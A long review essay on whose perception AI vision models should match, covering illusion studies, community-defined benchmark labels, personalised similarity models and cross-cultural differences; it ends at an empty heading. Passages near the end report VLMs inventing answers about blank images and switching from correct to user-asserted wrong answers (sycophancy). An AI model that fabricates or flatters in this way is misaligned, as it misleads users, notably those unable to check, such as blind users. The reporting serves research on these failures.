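In *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks*, Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2026) tested 79 people online. One group of 35 saw 40 greyscale pictures for a tenth of a second each and clicked where the centre of the object (such as a bear or a chair) had been. Two groups of 22 did the same after watching stripes drift for 30 seconds, with another three seconds of stripes before each picture. The stripes drifted right for one group and left for the other.

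People who had watched stripes drift right placed the objects 0.20° further left on average than people who had seen no stripes. Those who had watched stripes drift left placed them 0.13° further right. Vertical positions didn't change. The larger shift is about a tenth of a thumb's width at arm's length. Each condition had different participants, so the shifts are differences between group averages and don't show how many individuals experienced the illusion.

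The team also recorded from neurons in two macaques, in the inferior temporal cortex, an area important for recognising objects. They fitted a formula that predicted an object's position from the neurons' activity on trials without stripes, then applied it to trials where drifting stripes came before the object. The predicted position moved 0.71° to the left after rightward drift and 0.14° to the right after leftward drift, though the second shift was too small to distinguish from chance. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen, so we don't know what they would have reported seeing.

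The nine artificial networks were vision networks, not VLMs. Seven process one still image at a time, so earlier movement can't affect them. The researchers gave five of these seven simulated fatigue, in which each unit's activity fell at rates taken from the macaque neurons. They showed the drifting stripes to SlowFast and ConvRNN, the two networks that can process sequences of images. The table gives the gap between the positions after leftward and rightward drift.

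| Observer | Gap in position |
|---|---|
| People | 0.33° |
| Macaque neurons | 0.84° |
| Five still-image networks with simulated fatigue | 0.002° or less |
| SlowFast | 0.019° |
| ConvRNN | −0.002° |

The researchers produced the shift artificially by altering the features of three networks with a transformation fitted to the macaque recordings. The networks' position estimates then moved in the same directions as people's. But those recordings already contained the shift. The result shows that the networks' features can represent the illusion, but it doesn't show that any realistic training would produce it.

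Yakubovskaya and colleagues suggest training future networks on tasks such as estimating position after motion. As Nautilus points out, they did not test these proposals or show that adding the effect would improve a network's performance. Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026) lists among its key facts that AI needs such training to work safely and intuitively alongside people, but the experiment didn't examine that claim. Spider's Web's *Pokazali to złudzenie ludziom, małpom i sztucznej inteligencji* (2026), a Polish article on the study, says by contrast that the networks, which gave the position of the object, were paradoxically more correct.

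Some networks make human-like errors without any training on human judgements. According to Discover's *Optical Illusions Can Trick Artificial Intelligence, Just Like They Fool Us*, a network called PredNet, which learned to predict the next frame of a video, treated the still image Rotating Snakes as moving, but not a version that people see as still. Nautilus' *AI Can See Optical Illusions* (2026) describes a similar network that produced faint colours in response to Benham's Top, a spinning black-and-white disc in which people see colours. Nobody trained these networks to have illusions, which fits Kar's idea that illusions are by-products of useful processing. A developer who wants measurements therefore can't assume that a network is free of human-like errors.

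### Chen's illusion experiment

Unlike the York networks, VLMs can produce verbal predictions of what people would see. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (Chen, 2026) tested whether they can predict people's responses to illusions that the models themselves judge correctly. The human data came from an earlier experiment in which 256 people made fast choices about ten types of illusion, such as which of two red lines was longer. Chen remade the images with the same software and showed them to three leading commercial models. Each model was asked to give, in the same reply, its own choice and an estimate of the percentage of adults who would choose each option.

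Chen reports each illusion effect as a share of the human effect. Suppose people get 45% of the misleading figures wrong and 5% of the helpful ones, so the human effect is 40 percentage points. A model with an effect of 8 points would then show 20% of the human effect.

| Model | Effect in its own answers | Effect in its estimates of people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 76% |
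| GPT-6 Sol | 8% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 85% |

The estimates also predicted which images mislead people much better than the models' own answers did. Their correlation with human errors across images was between 0.66 and 0.76, compared with 0.10 to 0.30 for the models' answers. The people had to choose quickly, so haste may account for some of the gap between them and the models.

The averages hide some large errors. In the Poggendorff illusion, a slanted line passes behind a strip and its two visible parts look misaligned. The illusion is strong in people, but Gemini and Sol estimated almost no effect. In the Zöllner illusion, short strokes make parallel lines look tilted. The effect was weak in the human data, but Opus and Gemini gave estimates four to five times too large. Chen notes that nobody could have found these errors without the human data.

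A change of prompt could make one model give the human answer. Chen used a persona prompt, which tells a model to answer as a described person, in this case a young adult. Gemini's illusion effect rose from 20% to 84% of the human value, and its new errors tended to fall on the images that mislead people. The same sort of prompt barely changed the answers of Opus and Sol. Chen attributes Gemini's change to recall of a known effect, because the model can produce the human error once it knows which way people err. Age personas also failed to reproduce the measured differences between age groups. (Chen's other experiments, on personas for low vision, colour blindness and subtitle viewers, raise further doubts about what personas can do.)

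Even a close match with people can have the wrong cause. The Müller-Lyer figure is a line with a pair of fins at each end. People see the line as longer when the fins extend outward beyond it and shorter when they point inward along it. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the only one of 11 open models to pass Chen's control images, showed an effect 99% as large as the human one. But only the outward fins misled the model.

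When Chen asked for lengths in pixels, the model added about half a pixel for every pixel of outward fin. Moving the fins 24 pixels away from the line removed 82% of the effect. The model was apparently counting part of the fins as line, which happened to match the human average. It would wrongly predict how people see figures with inward-pointing fins.

### Giving both answers

Chen's results remove much of the conflict between the two sides. A model asked about the bars can answer that both are four centimetres long and that most people will see the upper one as longer. Users need the measurement to correct their mistakes, and designers need the prediction to anticipate them. The model can make that prediction without measuring less accurately. A good warning about a misleading chart needs both, because the model has to read the true figures and predict that the reader will come away with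 a different impression.

Kar's group could fairly reply that all ten of Chen's illusions are of types psychologists have already studied, so the models may have learned about them from text. A new instrument panel or headset display might create an illusion that nobody has described. A network that shared the computations behind human vision might predict it, whereas a VLM that relied on recall could not. This is a good reason to build models of human vision, but such a model could predict the illusion while a separate system did the measuring.

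The two-part answer also works only if the system can give two answers. A model like DreamSim returns one distance between two images, and a program that ranks pictures by similarity has to put them in one order. The developer of such a system still has to choose between the measurement and the percept, or train two models and decide when to use each.

### When the user does not say which answer is wanted

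When someone asks which line is longer, the conversation often makes clear whether they want to know the measurement or how the lines look. Someone cutting shelves wants the measurement, while someone designing a shop window probably wants to know how the display will look. When the context is unclear, the measurement is the better default for a sighted user, who can already see how the picture looks. A blind user can't, and may want to know what other people will see at least as much as the measurement.

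A model could always give both the measurement and people's likely answer, but the two agree for most pictures, so it would be better to mention people's answer only when it differs. This depends on the model knowing when the two differ, and Chen's results show where that would fail. Suppose a decorator asks whether the two visible parts of a pipe running diagonally behind a pillar line up. Gemini or Sol might correctly say that they do, without warning that visitors will see a break.

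What most people see can also be a poor guide to what a particular user sees. Discover describes a 2026 experiment on the Rotating Snakes illusion in which everyone in a group with an average age of about 23 saw movement, compared with 16% of a group with an average age of 74. If a model tells a 74-year-old that most people see the rings turn, that may be true of the population but not of that user or most people their age.

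### Appraisals

The two-part answer has a more serious problem with "does this street look safe?", because there is no measurement for the first part. A model could report crime or accident figures, but these bear on whether the street is safe, not whether it looks safe. A street with very little crime can look frightening at night, and someone who wants to know why people avoid it is asking about how it looks.

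That leaves only the second part, a prediction of what people will say, and the physical facts can't determine whose answers to predict. Pooling answers can produce a figure that describes nobody, as in the earlier example of 100 people judging similar streets. A model that had the two groups' figures could give them separately, but it would then be reporting the judgements of particular groups.

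A defender of the physical facts might have the model describe the street and let the user judge how safe it looks. The model could report two streetlights, no pedestrians and a boarded-up shop, all of which someone could check. This is often useful, and it avoids presenting one group's opinion as a fact about the street. But any photograph contains thousands of checkable facts, and the model has to pick a few. If it mentions the boarded-up shop and leaves out the flower boxes, it has already relied on somebody's idea of what makes a street look unsafe.

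## The case for a particular community or a particular user

The case for using a particular community as the reference observer is that if a description of a street has to rely on somebody's idea of what looks unsafe, the people who walk down that street have a good claim to supply it. Some researchers go further and fit a model to one person, so that it learns how that person sees rather than how people in general do.

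### Letting a community define the labels

In *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated*, Mushkani (2026) argues for aligning AI models to the judgements of particular communities. He focuses on VLMs that describe street scenes for planners and public consultations, where a label such as "comfortable" may influence what a city does.

Suppose three residents look at a photograph of a square. One calls it comfortable, one calls it safe, and the third ticks "cannot judge". A majority rule produces no winner, so the picture drops out of the score. Mushkani would report all three answers as a finding, because a planner needs to know when residents are split or when the photograph doesn't show enough to decide.

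He also wants benchmark builders to publish how well the annotators agreed on each question next to the model's score. A score that is poor for whether a street has trees may be close to the level of agreement between people on whether it feels inclusive.

His most ambitious proposal is negotiation, in which the people affected by a model's descriptions would help to choose the categories, definitions and scoring rules. Each revision would carry a version number and a record of who took part. Annotators normally answer questions that somebody else wrote, but here the community would also help to decide what is asked. A group of wheelchair users, for example, might want to split "accessible" into kerbs, slopes and door widths before they answer anything.

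Some of this is testable. A revision meant to make a category clearer should change agreement or the rate of "cannot judge" answers when people relabel the images. Mushkani also accepts that publishing agreement figures would have limited value if they never changed a comparison between models or a decision about using one.

Mushkani argues that benchmarks should include appraisals, not just objects such as trees and benches. Otherwise, planners would still ask models whether places look safe, and nobody would know how the answers related to residents' views. That seems right. His response to the complaint that negotiated labels make results hard to compare is less convincing. He proposes treating each revision as a separate task and reporting results on both versions. This could work in principle, but each revision would require paying for new annotations.

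### The Montreal benchmark

The evidence comes from *Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?* (2025), which introduced a small benchmark of 100 Montreal street scenes, half photographs and half photorealistic images from a text-to-image model. Twelve participants from seven community organisations filled in 230 forms in French, one to three per image. Each form covered 30 dimensions, from vegetation and seating to the overall impression of the place. Seven VLMs then filled in the same form.

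When the form allowed one answer, a model scored a point for matching the majority. When it allowed several, the score was the number of labels that both the model and the participants chose, divided by the number that either chose (the Jaccard index). If the participants chose trees, grass and bushes and the model chose only trees and grass, the score was 2/3.

The seven models' average scores over all 30 dimensions ranged from 0.16 for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.31 for a version of Claude Sonnet. Most of the models did better on visible features than on appraisals. They all date from 2025 or earlier, so these results are a poor guide to how current models would score.

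Mushkani measured agreement among the participants with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Models tended to score higher on dimensions where people agreed more. He shows this in a scatter plot, which has an upward trend with clear exceptions, but he doesn't report a correlation coefficient.

| Dimension | Agreement among participants | Average model score |
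|---|---|---|
| Human presence | Among the highest | 0.39 to 0.47 |
| Economic activities | Among the highest | Middling |
| Spatial configuration (such as open or enclosed) | Moderate | 0.39 to 0.47 |
| Size of the space | Among the lowest, or unstable | 0.39 to 0.47 |

The trend may arise because models and people find the same questions hard, but part of it probably comes from how the consensus was calculated. With an average of 2.3 forms per image, the consensus on a contested question depends on one or two people, and no model could match it reliably. For questions with multiple answers, the rule also kept every label that at least half of the annotators chose, so one vote was enough with two annotators but not with three. A low score can therefore come from an unstable consensus as much as from a weak model, which is a good reason to publish the agreement figures.

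For overall impression, each participant had to choose one label from a list that included "inviting", "accessible", "comfortable" and "safe and secure". Participants most often chose "accessible" or "comfortable", while several models answered "not applicable" more often than participants did. This is partly because the models were told to use "not applicable" whenever the evidence was unclear, whereas participants treated "cannot judge" as a separate answer. Allowing only one label also creates disagreement, because two people who both find a square comfortable and safe can pick different labels and be counted as disagreeing.

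The benchmark doesn't show that communities differ. As Mushkani acknowledges, twelve people are too few to compare groups. Answering that question requires the much larger surveys of group differences.

### Fitting a model to one person

Members of the same community can also see the same picture differently. Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments*, adapted DreamSim separately to each of eight people. Each person had 45 minutes to arrange the same 100 photographs.

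DreamSim turns each image into an embedding of 1,792 numbers. Chong and colleagues left the embeddings alone and learned a set of 1,792 weights for each person, one for each number. The similarity of images i and j for person k is then

S_k(i,j) = cos(w_k ⊙ e_i, w_k ⊙ e_j)

where e_i and e_j are the two embeddings, w_k is the person's list of weights, ⊙ means multiplying two lists number by number, and cos is cosine similarity.

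Two images with the very short embeddings (1,1) and (1,0) have the same first feature but differ in the second. Their unweighted similarity is 1/√2, or about 0.71. For someone with weights (2,1), the embeddings become (2,1) and (2,0), and the similarity rises to 0.89. For someone with weights (1,2), they become (1,2) and (1,0), and it falls to 0.45. The two images are therefore much more similar for the first person than for the second.

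Training adjusts the weights to best reproduce a person's arrangement, with a penalty for moving them away from 1, the value at which the model is the original DreamSim. Without some such constraint, the 1,792 adjustable weights could easily fit chance details of a single arrangement.

To test the personalised versions, the team fitted the weights on 80 of the photographs and predicted the similarities of the 190 pairs among the other 20, repeating this over many splits. The rank correlation with each person's judgements averaged 0.245 for the original DreamSim and 0.314 for the personalised versions, and it rose for all eight people.

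The gain is consistent but small. Squaring the correlations suggests that the model went from explaining about 6% of the variation in the ranks to about 10%. Some of the gain may not come from tailoring the model to individuals. DreamSim learned from choices between pictures of the same kind of thing, while these people arranged a variety of everyday scenes, so retuning it on anybody's arrangement might have helped. The fairest comparison would have been with a DreamSim retuned on all eight arrangements together, but Chong and colleagues used the original.

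Pairs of people who arranged the photographs in similar ways also ended up with similar models, with a correlation of 0.77 over the 28 possible pairs. This is better evidence that the weights capture something personal. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) adds the missing comparison between tuning to an individual and tuning to the group, on the simpler task of recognising digits. For four of the five classifiers tested, individual tuning did better mainly on the images that divided people most, which makes sense because there is nothing to personalise where everyone gives the same answer.

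Chong and colleagues studied models of brain responses, not deployed assistants, and did not put questions to a VLM. They wanted models that predict a person's brain activity from an image and also reflect which images that person finds alike. Such models could help researchers reconstruct what someone is seeing or imagining. The team used DreamSim's similarities to retune a brain model for each participant. The correlation between the brain model and the person's own judgements rose from 0.192 before retuning to 0.287 with the original DreamSim and 0.377 with the personalised one. However, the models became about 9% less accurate at predicting brain activity.

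### Personalised attention

An earlier project used brain recordings instead of people's reports. In *Shifting Attention to You*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) fitted 15 versions of a CLIP-based model, each to one person's magnetoencephalography (MEG) data. MEG measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces and can track the response to a picture millisecond by millisecond.

On 18 images held back from training, people whose recordings differed more also tended to have models that differed more (a correlation of 0.659). In one example, two people's models diverged most 325 milliseconds after a picture appeared. Zhao and colleagues suggest that one person was attending to the background while the other focused on the object in the middle. The maps of what each person attends to come from the models, not from an eye tracker.

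A model that predicts someone's brain activity well may still predict their judgements poorly. Among the eight people Chong and colleagues studied, those with similar brain responses did not tend to make similar judgements (the correlation was −0.19, indistinguishable from zero with so few people). Brain data was also less useful than judgements at the group level. In Zhao and colleagues' study, training on pooled brain recordings raised the model's correlation with human similarity judgements from 0.32 to 0.65, while training on judgements raised it to 0.78. Asking people is also much cheaper than scanning them.

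*Personalized Image Descriptions from Attention Sequences* (Xue, Le and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what an assistant does. Its system learns an embedding for each person from where they look and how they word things, then uses it to describe images as that person would. This could make descriptions feel natural, but users don't always need a description of what they would have noticed anyway.

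### A colour-blind user and two wires

Suppose a man who can't tell red from green holds up a red wire and a green wire and asks whether they match. He is asking because they look the same to him.

If a model simply matched the perception of a man who can't tell red from green, it would rate a red wire and a green wire as identical, and relying on it could get him electrocuted. Suppose the second number in the short embeddings records how red or green a wire is, and the first records everything else. In the reweighting formula, his weight on the second number would be about 0. With weights (1,0), both wires become (1,0), and their similarity is exactly 1.

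The user who asks what colour each wire is wants the typical viewer's answer. Measuring the light from each wire and converting the result to a colour with the CIE standard observer would serve him just as well.

Defenders of the individual view can reply that each user should choose the reference observer, and that this man would choose somebody with ordinary colour vision. This position is sensible, but it differs from the original view because it lets the user decide whose perception is the standard and no longer treats the user's own perception as correct.

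Information about how a colour-blind user sees is still useful. A model could use it to tell him that two wires will look alike to him but that one is red and the other green, which is a better warning than the colour names alone. If he asks whether he will be able to tell two lines apart on a slide, the model should answer based on his colour vision, because an answer based on typical vision would mislead him.

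### A blind user and an outfit

A blind woman points her phone at a mirror and asks whether her outfit looks good. The model can't settle the question by measurement, and it can't match her visual judgement of the outfit because she has none. She may still have firm views about clothes, especially if she lost her sight as an adult.

A user who asks about an outfit can say what it is for and whose opinion matters to her. She probably wants to know how the interviewers will see it if she is going to a job interview at a bank, or what her friends will think if she is meeting people who like loud shirts. Aligning the model to her therefore means aligning it to a community that she chooses. If she isn't asked, the model's answer will reflect the taste of whoever labelled its training data.

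She also can't check the answer. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) asked nine open VLMs questions about images they had replaced with blanks. In 28.1% of 9,000 cases, the model detected that something was wrong with the image but made up an answer anyway. About 80% of those replies contained no sign that the image was blank. The Qwen3-VL models declined to answer in 93% to 98% of cases, while Pixtral-12B committed to an answer in 72%.

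A blank image is an extreme test, and no blind users took part, but a thumb over the lens or a dark room could produce a similar image. A sighted user would notice the mistake at once. For this woman, "I can't see the outfit" is far more useful than a compliment, which supports Mushkani's case for treating abstentions as proper answers.

### Which communities count

A street matters to its residents and shopkeepers, the commuters who cut through it and the people who avoid it because it frightens them. Choosing seven community organisations settles a good deal about whose answers will count. People who belong to an organisation and have a free afternoon are also more likely to take part.

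Mushkani concedes that negotiation raises questions of representation, authority and resources, and that no single protocol resolves them. He replies that a written procedure gives people something to contest. This is an advantage over a crowd of anonymous annotators, whose influence is just as great and much harder to spot. But his reply leaves open who prevails if two groups have both been heard and still disagree.

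A VLM often doesn't have to choose between different groups' judgements. If somebody has asked both groups, it can report that residents mostly find a street safe and that women walking home at night mostly don't. A choice is unavoidable when a city has money to light only one street, but that is a political decision, and it would be a mistake to leave it to a benchmark.

### How small a group can be

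Residents can be divided by age, older residents by eyesight, and so on down to a single person. Each division leaves fewer answers to learn from, so critics can fairly ask whether the figure for a small group is just noise.

The answer depends on how different the group is. In the earlier example of 100 people, the smaller group answered "unsafe" 20% of the time, while the pooled figure was 50%, an error of 30 percentage points for them. Suppose a researcher instead asks n randomly chosen members of the group one question each. The typical error of the resulting figure is

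√(0.2 × 0.8 / n) = 0.4 / √n

With 12 people from the group, the typical error is about 12 points, far better than the pooled figure. Even with two people it is 28 points, still very slightly better than the pooled figure. But if the pooled figure had been 25%, it would have been off by only 5 points, and the researcher would need more than 64 people from the group to do better. Small groups are therefore worth modelling separately when they differ a lot from everyone else. These calculations assume a random sample, and volunteers from an organisation are a weaker basis for an estimate.

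A developer can use both everyone's judgements and a particular group's by starting the model from everyone's average and moving it towards the group's answers as more of them come in. The penalty in the DreamSim study does this for individuals by keeping the weights near 1 unless the person's arrangement supports changing them.

Few users will spend 45 minutes arranging photographs to align an assistant with their own perception, and a record of how someone sees could help others tailor misleading images to that person. Describing the user in a persona prompt would be much easier, if it worked.

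### Matching a user's perception or agreeing with the user

The most serious worry about the individual view is that a model meant to match its user's perception will agree with whatever the user claims to see. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model sides with the user against the evidence. In one example from *PENDULUM* (2025), a sycophancy benchmark, two models correctly counted three football players in a picture, but both said two when the prompt hinted at that number.

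Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Talked Out of the Truth*. They took 462 questions about images, covering clock faces, pathology slides, mathematical figures and scenes designed to reveal racial stereotypes. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly on its own, then had a user assert a specific wrong answer, either with the question or after the model had answered. The table gives the share of cases in which the model switched to the user's answer, averaged over five ways of phrasing the claim.

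| Model | Claim made with the question | Claim made after the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17% | 24% |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 43% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 54% |

(Grok's second figure rests on incomplete data.)

The plainest phrasing was the most effective. When the claim came with the question, "The answer is X" changed 58% of answers on average, while "I am absolutely convinced the answer is X" changed about 24%. A tendency to please users doesn't easily explain this, since the convinced user presumably cares more. The models may treat the flat statement as information supplied with the question, and the statement of conviction as only an opinion. Either way, the user's claim replaced what the model had correctly read from the image.

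The models' reasoning yielded to the user's claim most often on pathology slides, about 64% of the time when the claim came with the question and 71% when it came afterwards. The rate for clocks was 53% when the claim came with the question, but that figure is unreliable because no model had read more than 17 of the 62 clocks correctly to begin with.

Islam and colleagues also retested questions on which a model had yielded to the user's claim under all five phrasings. They gave the model its own earlier, correct reasoning and left the user's claim in place. In three models, this restored the right answer in 79% of cases on the mathematical figures but only 31% on the pathology slides. Judgements that depend mainly on looking seem harder to protect than ones the model can derive in steps.

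These results don't mean a model should ignore its users. Without any pressure, the five models answered only 46% to 67% of the questions correctly, so a user who disagreed would often have been right. By design, the study leaves out cases where giving way would have corrected a mistake.

A defender of the individual view can answer the worry by separating reports of a user's own experience from claims about the picture. The model should normally believe a user who says "The upper bar looks longer to me", but it should check the claim "The upper bar is longer". It could accept the first and reject the second in the same reply. The man with the wires is also reporting his own experience when he says that both look brown to him.

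This separation fails for appraisals. If a user says that a street looks safe and the model agrees, it may have learned how that user sees streets, or it may just be agreeing, and there is no correct answer that would show which. Having the model predict the user's judgement first can distinguish the two, because it can't copy a judgement it hasn't seen. Chong and colleagues tested each person's model this way, on photographs it had not been fitted to. An assistant could likewise predict how a street will look to the user before the user gives an opinion, and a developer could then check how often it was right. That requires a record of the user's earlier judgements, which the blind woman asking about her outfit can't provide.

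## How much people differ in what they see

The case for a community or personal standard depends on how much people's judgements differ. If people looking at the same street nearly always report the same thing, the average of many observers' judgements serves everyone, and an assistant doesn't need a record of its user's earlier judgements. If some people consistently see the street differently, the average serves them worse than it serves others.

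### Separating stable differences from noise

With repeated answers from the same people, a researcher can tell stable disagreement from noise by comparing three rates:

- how often people repeat their own answers
- how often two members of the same group agree
- how often members of different groups agree

If people agree with themselves, their own group and outsiders at about the same rate, the disagreement is noise and pooling everyone's judgements loses nothing. If they agree with themselves much more often than with anyone else, the differences are personal, which supports fitting a model to each user. If they agree with their own group almost as often as with themselves, but less often with outsiders, a community standard would capture most of the difference.

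In the earlier example of 100 people judging similar streets, members of the larger group would repeat their own answers 58% of the time, and members of the smaller group 68%. Two people from different groups would agree 38% of the time. If all 100 people were undecided, all three rates would be 50%.

Researchers can compare group averages without repeating any questions, because independent errors mostly cancel out in a large group. If 500 women rate a set of streets as less safe than 500 men do, carelessness is an unlikely explanation. But most of the large studies make only this kind of comparison, which doesn't show how much of the disagreement within each group is stable.

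### Colour vision

Colour-vision deficiency is the clearest example of a stable difference in how things look to different people. The usual estimate is that about 8% of men and 0.5% of women with northern European ancestry have an inherited red-green deficiency, with lower rates in most other populations. The deficiency ranges from slight trouble telling some shades apart to the complete lack of one type of cone cell, and it lasts for life.

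Pooling hides a minority of this size almost completely. In a crowd with those rates and equal numbers of men and women, about 4% would have a deficiency. If a researcher drew five annotators at random for each image, people with a deficiency would be the majority for fewer than one image in a thousand, and this would be even rarer with larger panels.

### The dispute over the Müller-Lyer illusion

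Psychologists have argued for over a century about whether people from different cultures see illusions differently. Much of the argument concerns the Müller-Lyer figure, in which a line looks longer when the fins at its ends point outward. In the 1960s, Marshall Segall and his colleagues showed 12 versions of the figure to nearly 2,000 people from 16 societies. The illusion was strong among American students and almost absent among the San, hunter-gatherers in southern Africa. Segall's team suggested that people who grow up among right-angled buildings learn to treat the fins as the corners of rooms and houses.

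In 2010, Joseph Henrich and colleagues made this their leading example of how psychologists rely too heavily on people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") societies. Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, reply that culture almost certainly doesn't create the illusion. Their evidence includes the following:

- Guppies that had learned to swim to the longer of two lines for food chose the line that looks longer to people.
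- The illusion survives when dots or faces replace the fins.
- People experience it by touch when they trace raised lines, even if they have been blind from birth.
- Nine children in north India, blind from birth with cataracts, saw the illusion in every version of the figure soon after surgery gave them sight.

Henrich and colleagues object that nine children are a tiny sample and that the measure was crude. Amir and Firestone answer that if the children had been guessing, the chance of all nine showing the illusion would have been 1 in 512.

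They also found problems in the old data. Segall's team excluded participants who chose the line with outward fins every time, which could remove the people who saw the illusion most strongly. This and other rules removed more than half the participants from some samples. One tester admitted to an impulse to correct unexpected answers. The explanation based on buildings also fits the results poorly. The Bété of Ivory Coast lived in rectangular houses but showed a weak illusion, while the Zulu, most of whom lived in round houses, showed a slightly stronger illusion than average.

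This is a strong case against the claim that culture creates the illusion. But the choice of reference observer depends on a weaker claim, that groups differ in how strongly they see it, and the evidence from guppies has little bearing on that. Amir and Firestone themselves reanalysed measurements that the anthropologist W.H.R. Rivers published in the early 1900s and found some significant differences between groups. Most were between people who had used different versions of the apparatus. But in one of the more reliable differences, the Urali and Sholaga, who lived in the jungle in India, saw a stronger illusion than the Toda, who were also in India but were herders. This counts against the theory about buildings, but it is still a difference between groups.

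Amir and Firestone also cite evidence of stable differences between individuals. Gentaz and colleagues found in 2004 that people who were more susceptible to the illusion by sight were also more susceptible by touch. Random errors on two separate tasks would not be correlated in this way.

### Circles and rectangles in Namibia

Recent work with the Himba, an indigenous people in Namibia, supports the opposing view that what people see can differ greatly between groups. The most striking result concerns the Coffer illusion, a drawing that people can see as rectangular panels or as circles. In the preprint *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion*, 97% of participants from the US and UK saw only rectangles or saw rectangles first, while 96% of Himba participants from traditional villages saw only circles or saw circles first.

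If a developer pooled equal numbers from the two groups, about half the answers would be "rectangles first", which would describe neither group. But the groups differ mostly in what they notice first. blue News (2025) reports that 48% of the villagers saw only circles and under 2% saw only rectangles, so about half saw both. The drawing contains both patterns, and neither group is making a mistake.

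The Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle looks smaller when larger circles surround it, has a right answer because the circle's size can be measured. *Effects of Culture and the Urban Environment* compared 336 people from the UK, remote Himba villages and the nearest Namibian town. British children saw a robust illusion from the age of seven or eight, while Himba children in the villages showed none until nine or ten. Adult villagers still saw a weaker illusion than British adults, which means they judged size more accurately. A model trained on the British answers would therefore be further from both the circle's true size and the villagers' perception of it.

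Village children also showed a weaker illusion than town children, which suggests that surroundings matter. But towns and villages also differ in schooling and in how often people see printed pictures, and this comparison can't separate those influences from the effect of buildings.

Rogers (2025) reported in *Culture literally changes how we see the world* that the Coffer was one of six illusions in the study. The conference abstract *Beyond Muller-Lyer* describes "profound differences" between urban and rural participants and explicitly disputes Amir and Firestone's conclusion. A related preprint, *Visual illusions reveal wide range of cross-cultural differences in visual perception*, acknowledges that some earlier experiments found limited effects or used limited methods.

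Both sides could be right. The Müller-Lyer illusion may arise in every human population, while surroundings affect which pattern people pick out of an ambiguous drawing. The Himba results matter more for collecting annotations, because they suggest that annotators recruited entirely from cities could nearly all agree without representing everyone.

### Which streets look safe

Many models that rate streets were trained on data from Place Pulse 2.0, an MIT project that collected judgements of over 110,000 street images from people in 162 countries. In *Global urban visual perception varies across demographics and personalities*, Quintana, Gu and colleagues (2025) created a dataset called SPECS to find out what pooling such judgements hides. They recruited 1,000 people of 45 nationalities, with 200 each from Chile, the Netherlands, Nigeria, Singapore and the United States.

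The participants compared pairs of photographs from a set of 400, 80 of them from one city in each country. They chose which street looked safer, livelier, wealthier, more beautiful, more boring, more depressing or greener, and which looked better for walking, cycling or living nearby. For every question, they could answer that the two streets were the same. The researchers turned the choices into a score from 0 to 10 for each photograph, calculated separately for each group of participants.

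Scores differed significantly by gender more often than by any other demographic trait, and the safety question had the most differences within countries. Men's and women's safety scores also differed when the team combined all five countries. In the United States, safety scores differed between people on low incomes and those on middle or high incomes, and between people with bachelor's and postgraduate degrees. The team found no demographic differences for "boring" or "depressing", and none on any question in Chile or Singapore. Scores differed by personality about as often as by demographics, mainly by extraversion and conscientiousness.

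For these comparisons, Quintana and colleagues report which differences were statistically significant but not how large they were, and they write that they can't quantify how much people's profiles influence their answers. The significance results also need caution, because five demographic traits, ten questions and six sets of participants (each country and everyone together) allow up to 300 tests. If the groups didn't differ, about 15 of 300 tests would still be significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, and the team found eight.

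The gender difference in safety is more credible than the others because earlier studies also found that women rate streets with low safety scores as less safe than men do. The isolated results, such as an age difference over cycling in the Netherlands, could easily be due to chance.

The test could also miss large disagreements. It compared each group's average score over all the pictures, but scores based on pairwise choices are relative. If men always chose street A over street B and women always chose B over A, both groups would have the same average score for the two streets. So finding no difference for "boring" doesn't show that people agree about which streets are boring.

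The closest measure to an effect size is the gap between people's ratings of their own city and their ratings of the other four. These gaps ranged from 0.01 to 0.48 standard deviations. The largest was in Santiago, whose residents found the other cities more beautiful. But outsiders may share the residents' opinion, so a gap doesn't necessarily mean that the two groups disagree. For example, people from greater Amsterdam rated Amsterdam above the other cities on most of the positive questions, but so did the participants as a whole.

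Quintana and colleagues also tested a model trained on Place Pulse 2.0. Its median score was 15% higher than the participants' for "safe", 70% higher for "beautiful" and 32% lower for "boring". They conclude that developers should retrain such models on local data. This may be good advice, but some of the gap could come from how the model produces its scores. It learned to separate the top 5% of images from the bottom 5%, and its score is ten times the probability that an image belongs in the top group. The participants' scores come from wins and losses in pairs, so a 6 from the model and a 6 from the participants don't mean the same thing. Comparing how the model and the participants ranked the streets would be a better test.

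### Which streets look green

Greenery makes a useful comparison with safety because software can roughly measure it. In *It is not always greener on the other side*, Quintana, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the SPECS answers about which place looks greener with the share of each picture's pixels that show vegetation, and found an overall correlation of 0.64. They found no significant effect of gender, age, income, education or ethnicity on perceived greenery. The only personality effect was a difference between more and less agreeable people in Singapore.

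The researchers conclude that where people live matters, and they recommend asking residents instead of relying on a global model. Their evidence is mixed. When they trained a model to predict how green people from each country would find a picture, the raters' location contributed almost nothing to its predictions. The correlation between perceived and measured greenery also varied more with the city in the picture than with the raters' country.

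| Comparison | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Raters from one country, pictures of all cities | 0.47 (Nigeria) | 0.58 (Chile) |
| Raters from all countries, pictures of one city | 0.50 (Singapore) | 0.72 (Amsterdam) |

Correlations range much more widely for single combinations of rater group and city, from 0.19 when Americans judged Singapore to 0.70 when Chileans judged Amsterdam. But some combinations include as few as 54 pictures. With that many, a correlation of 0.45 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.21 to 0.64, so noise could account for much of the spread.

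### Which images seem harmful

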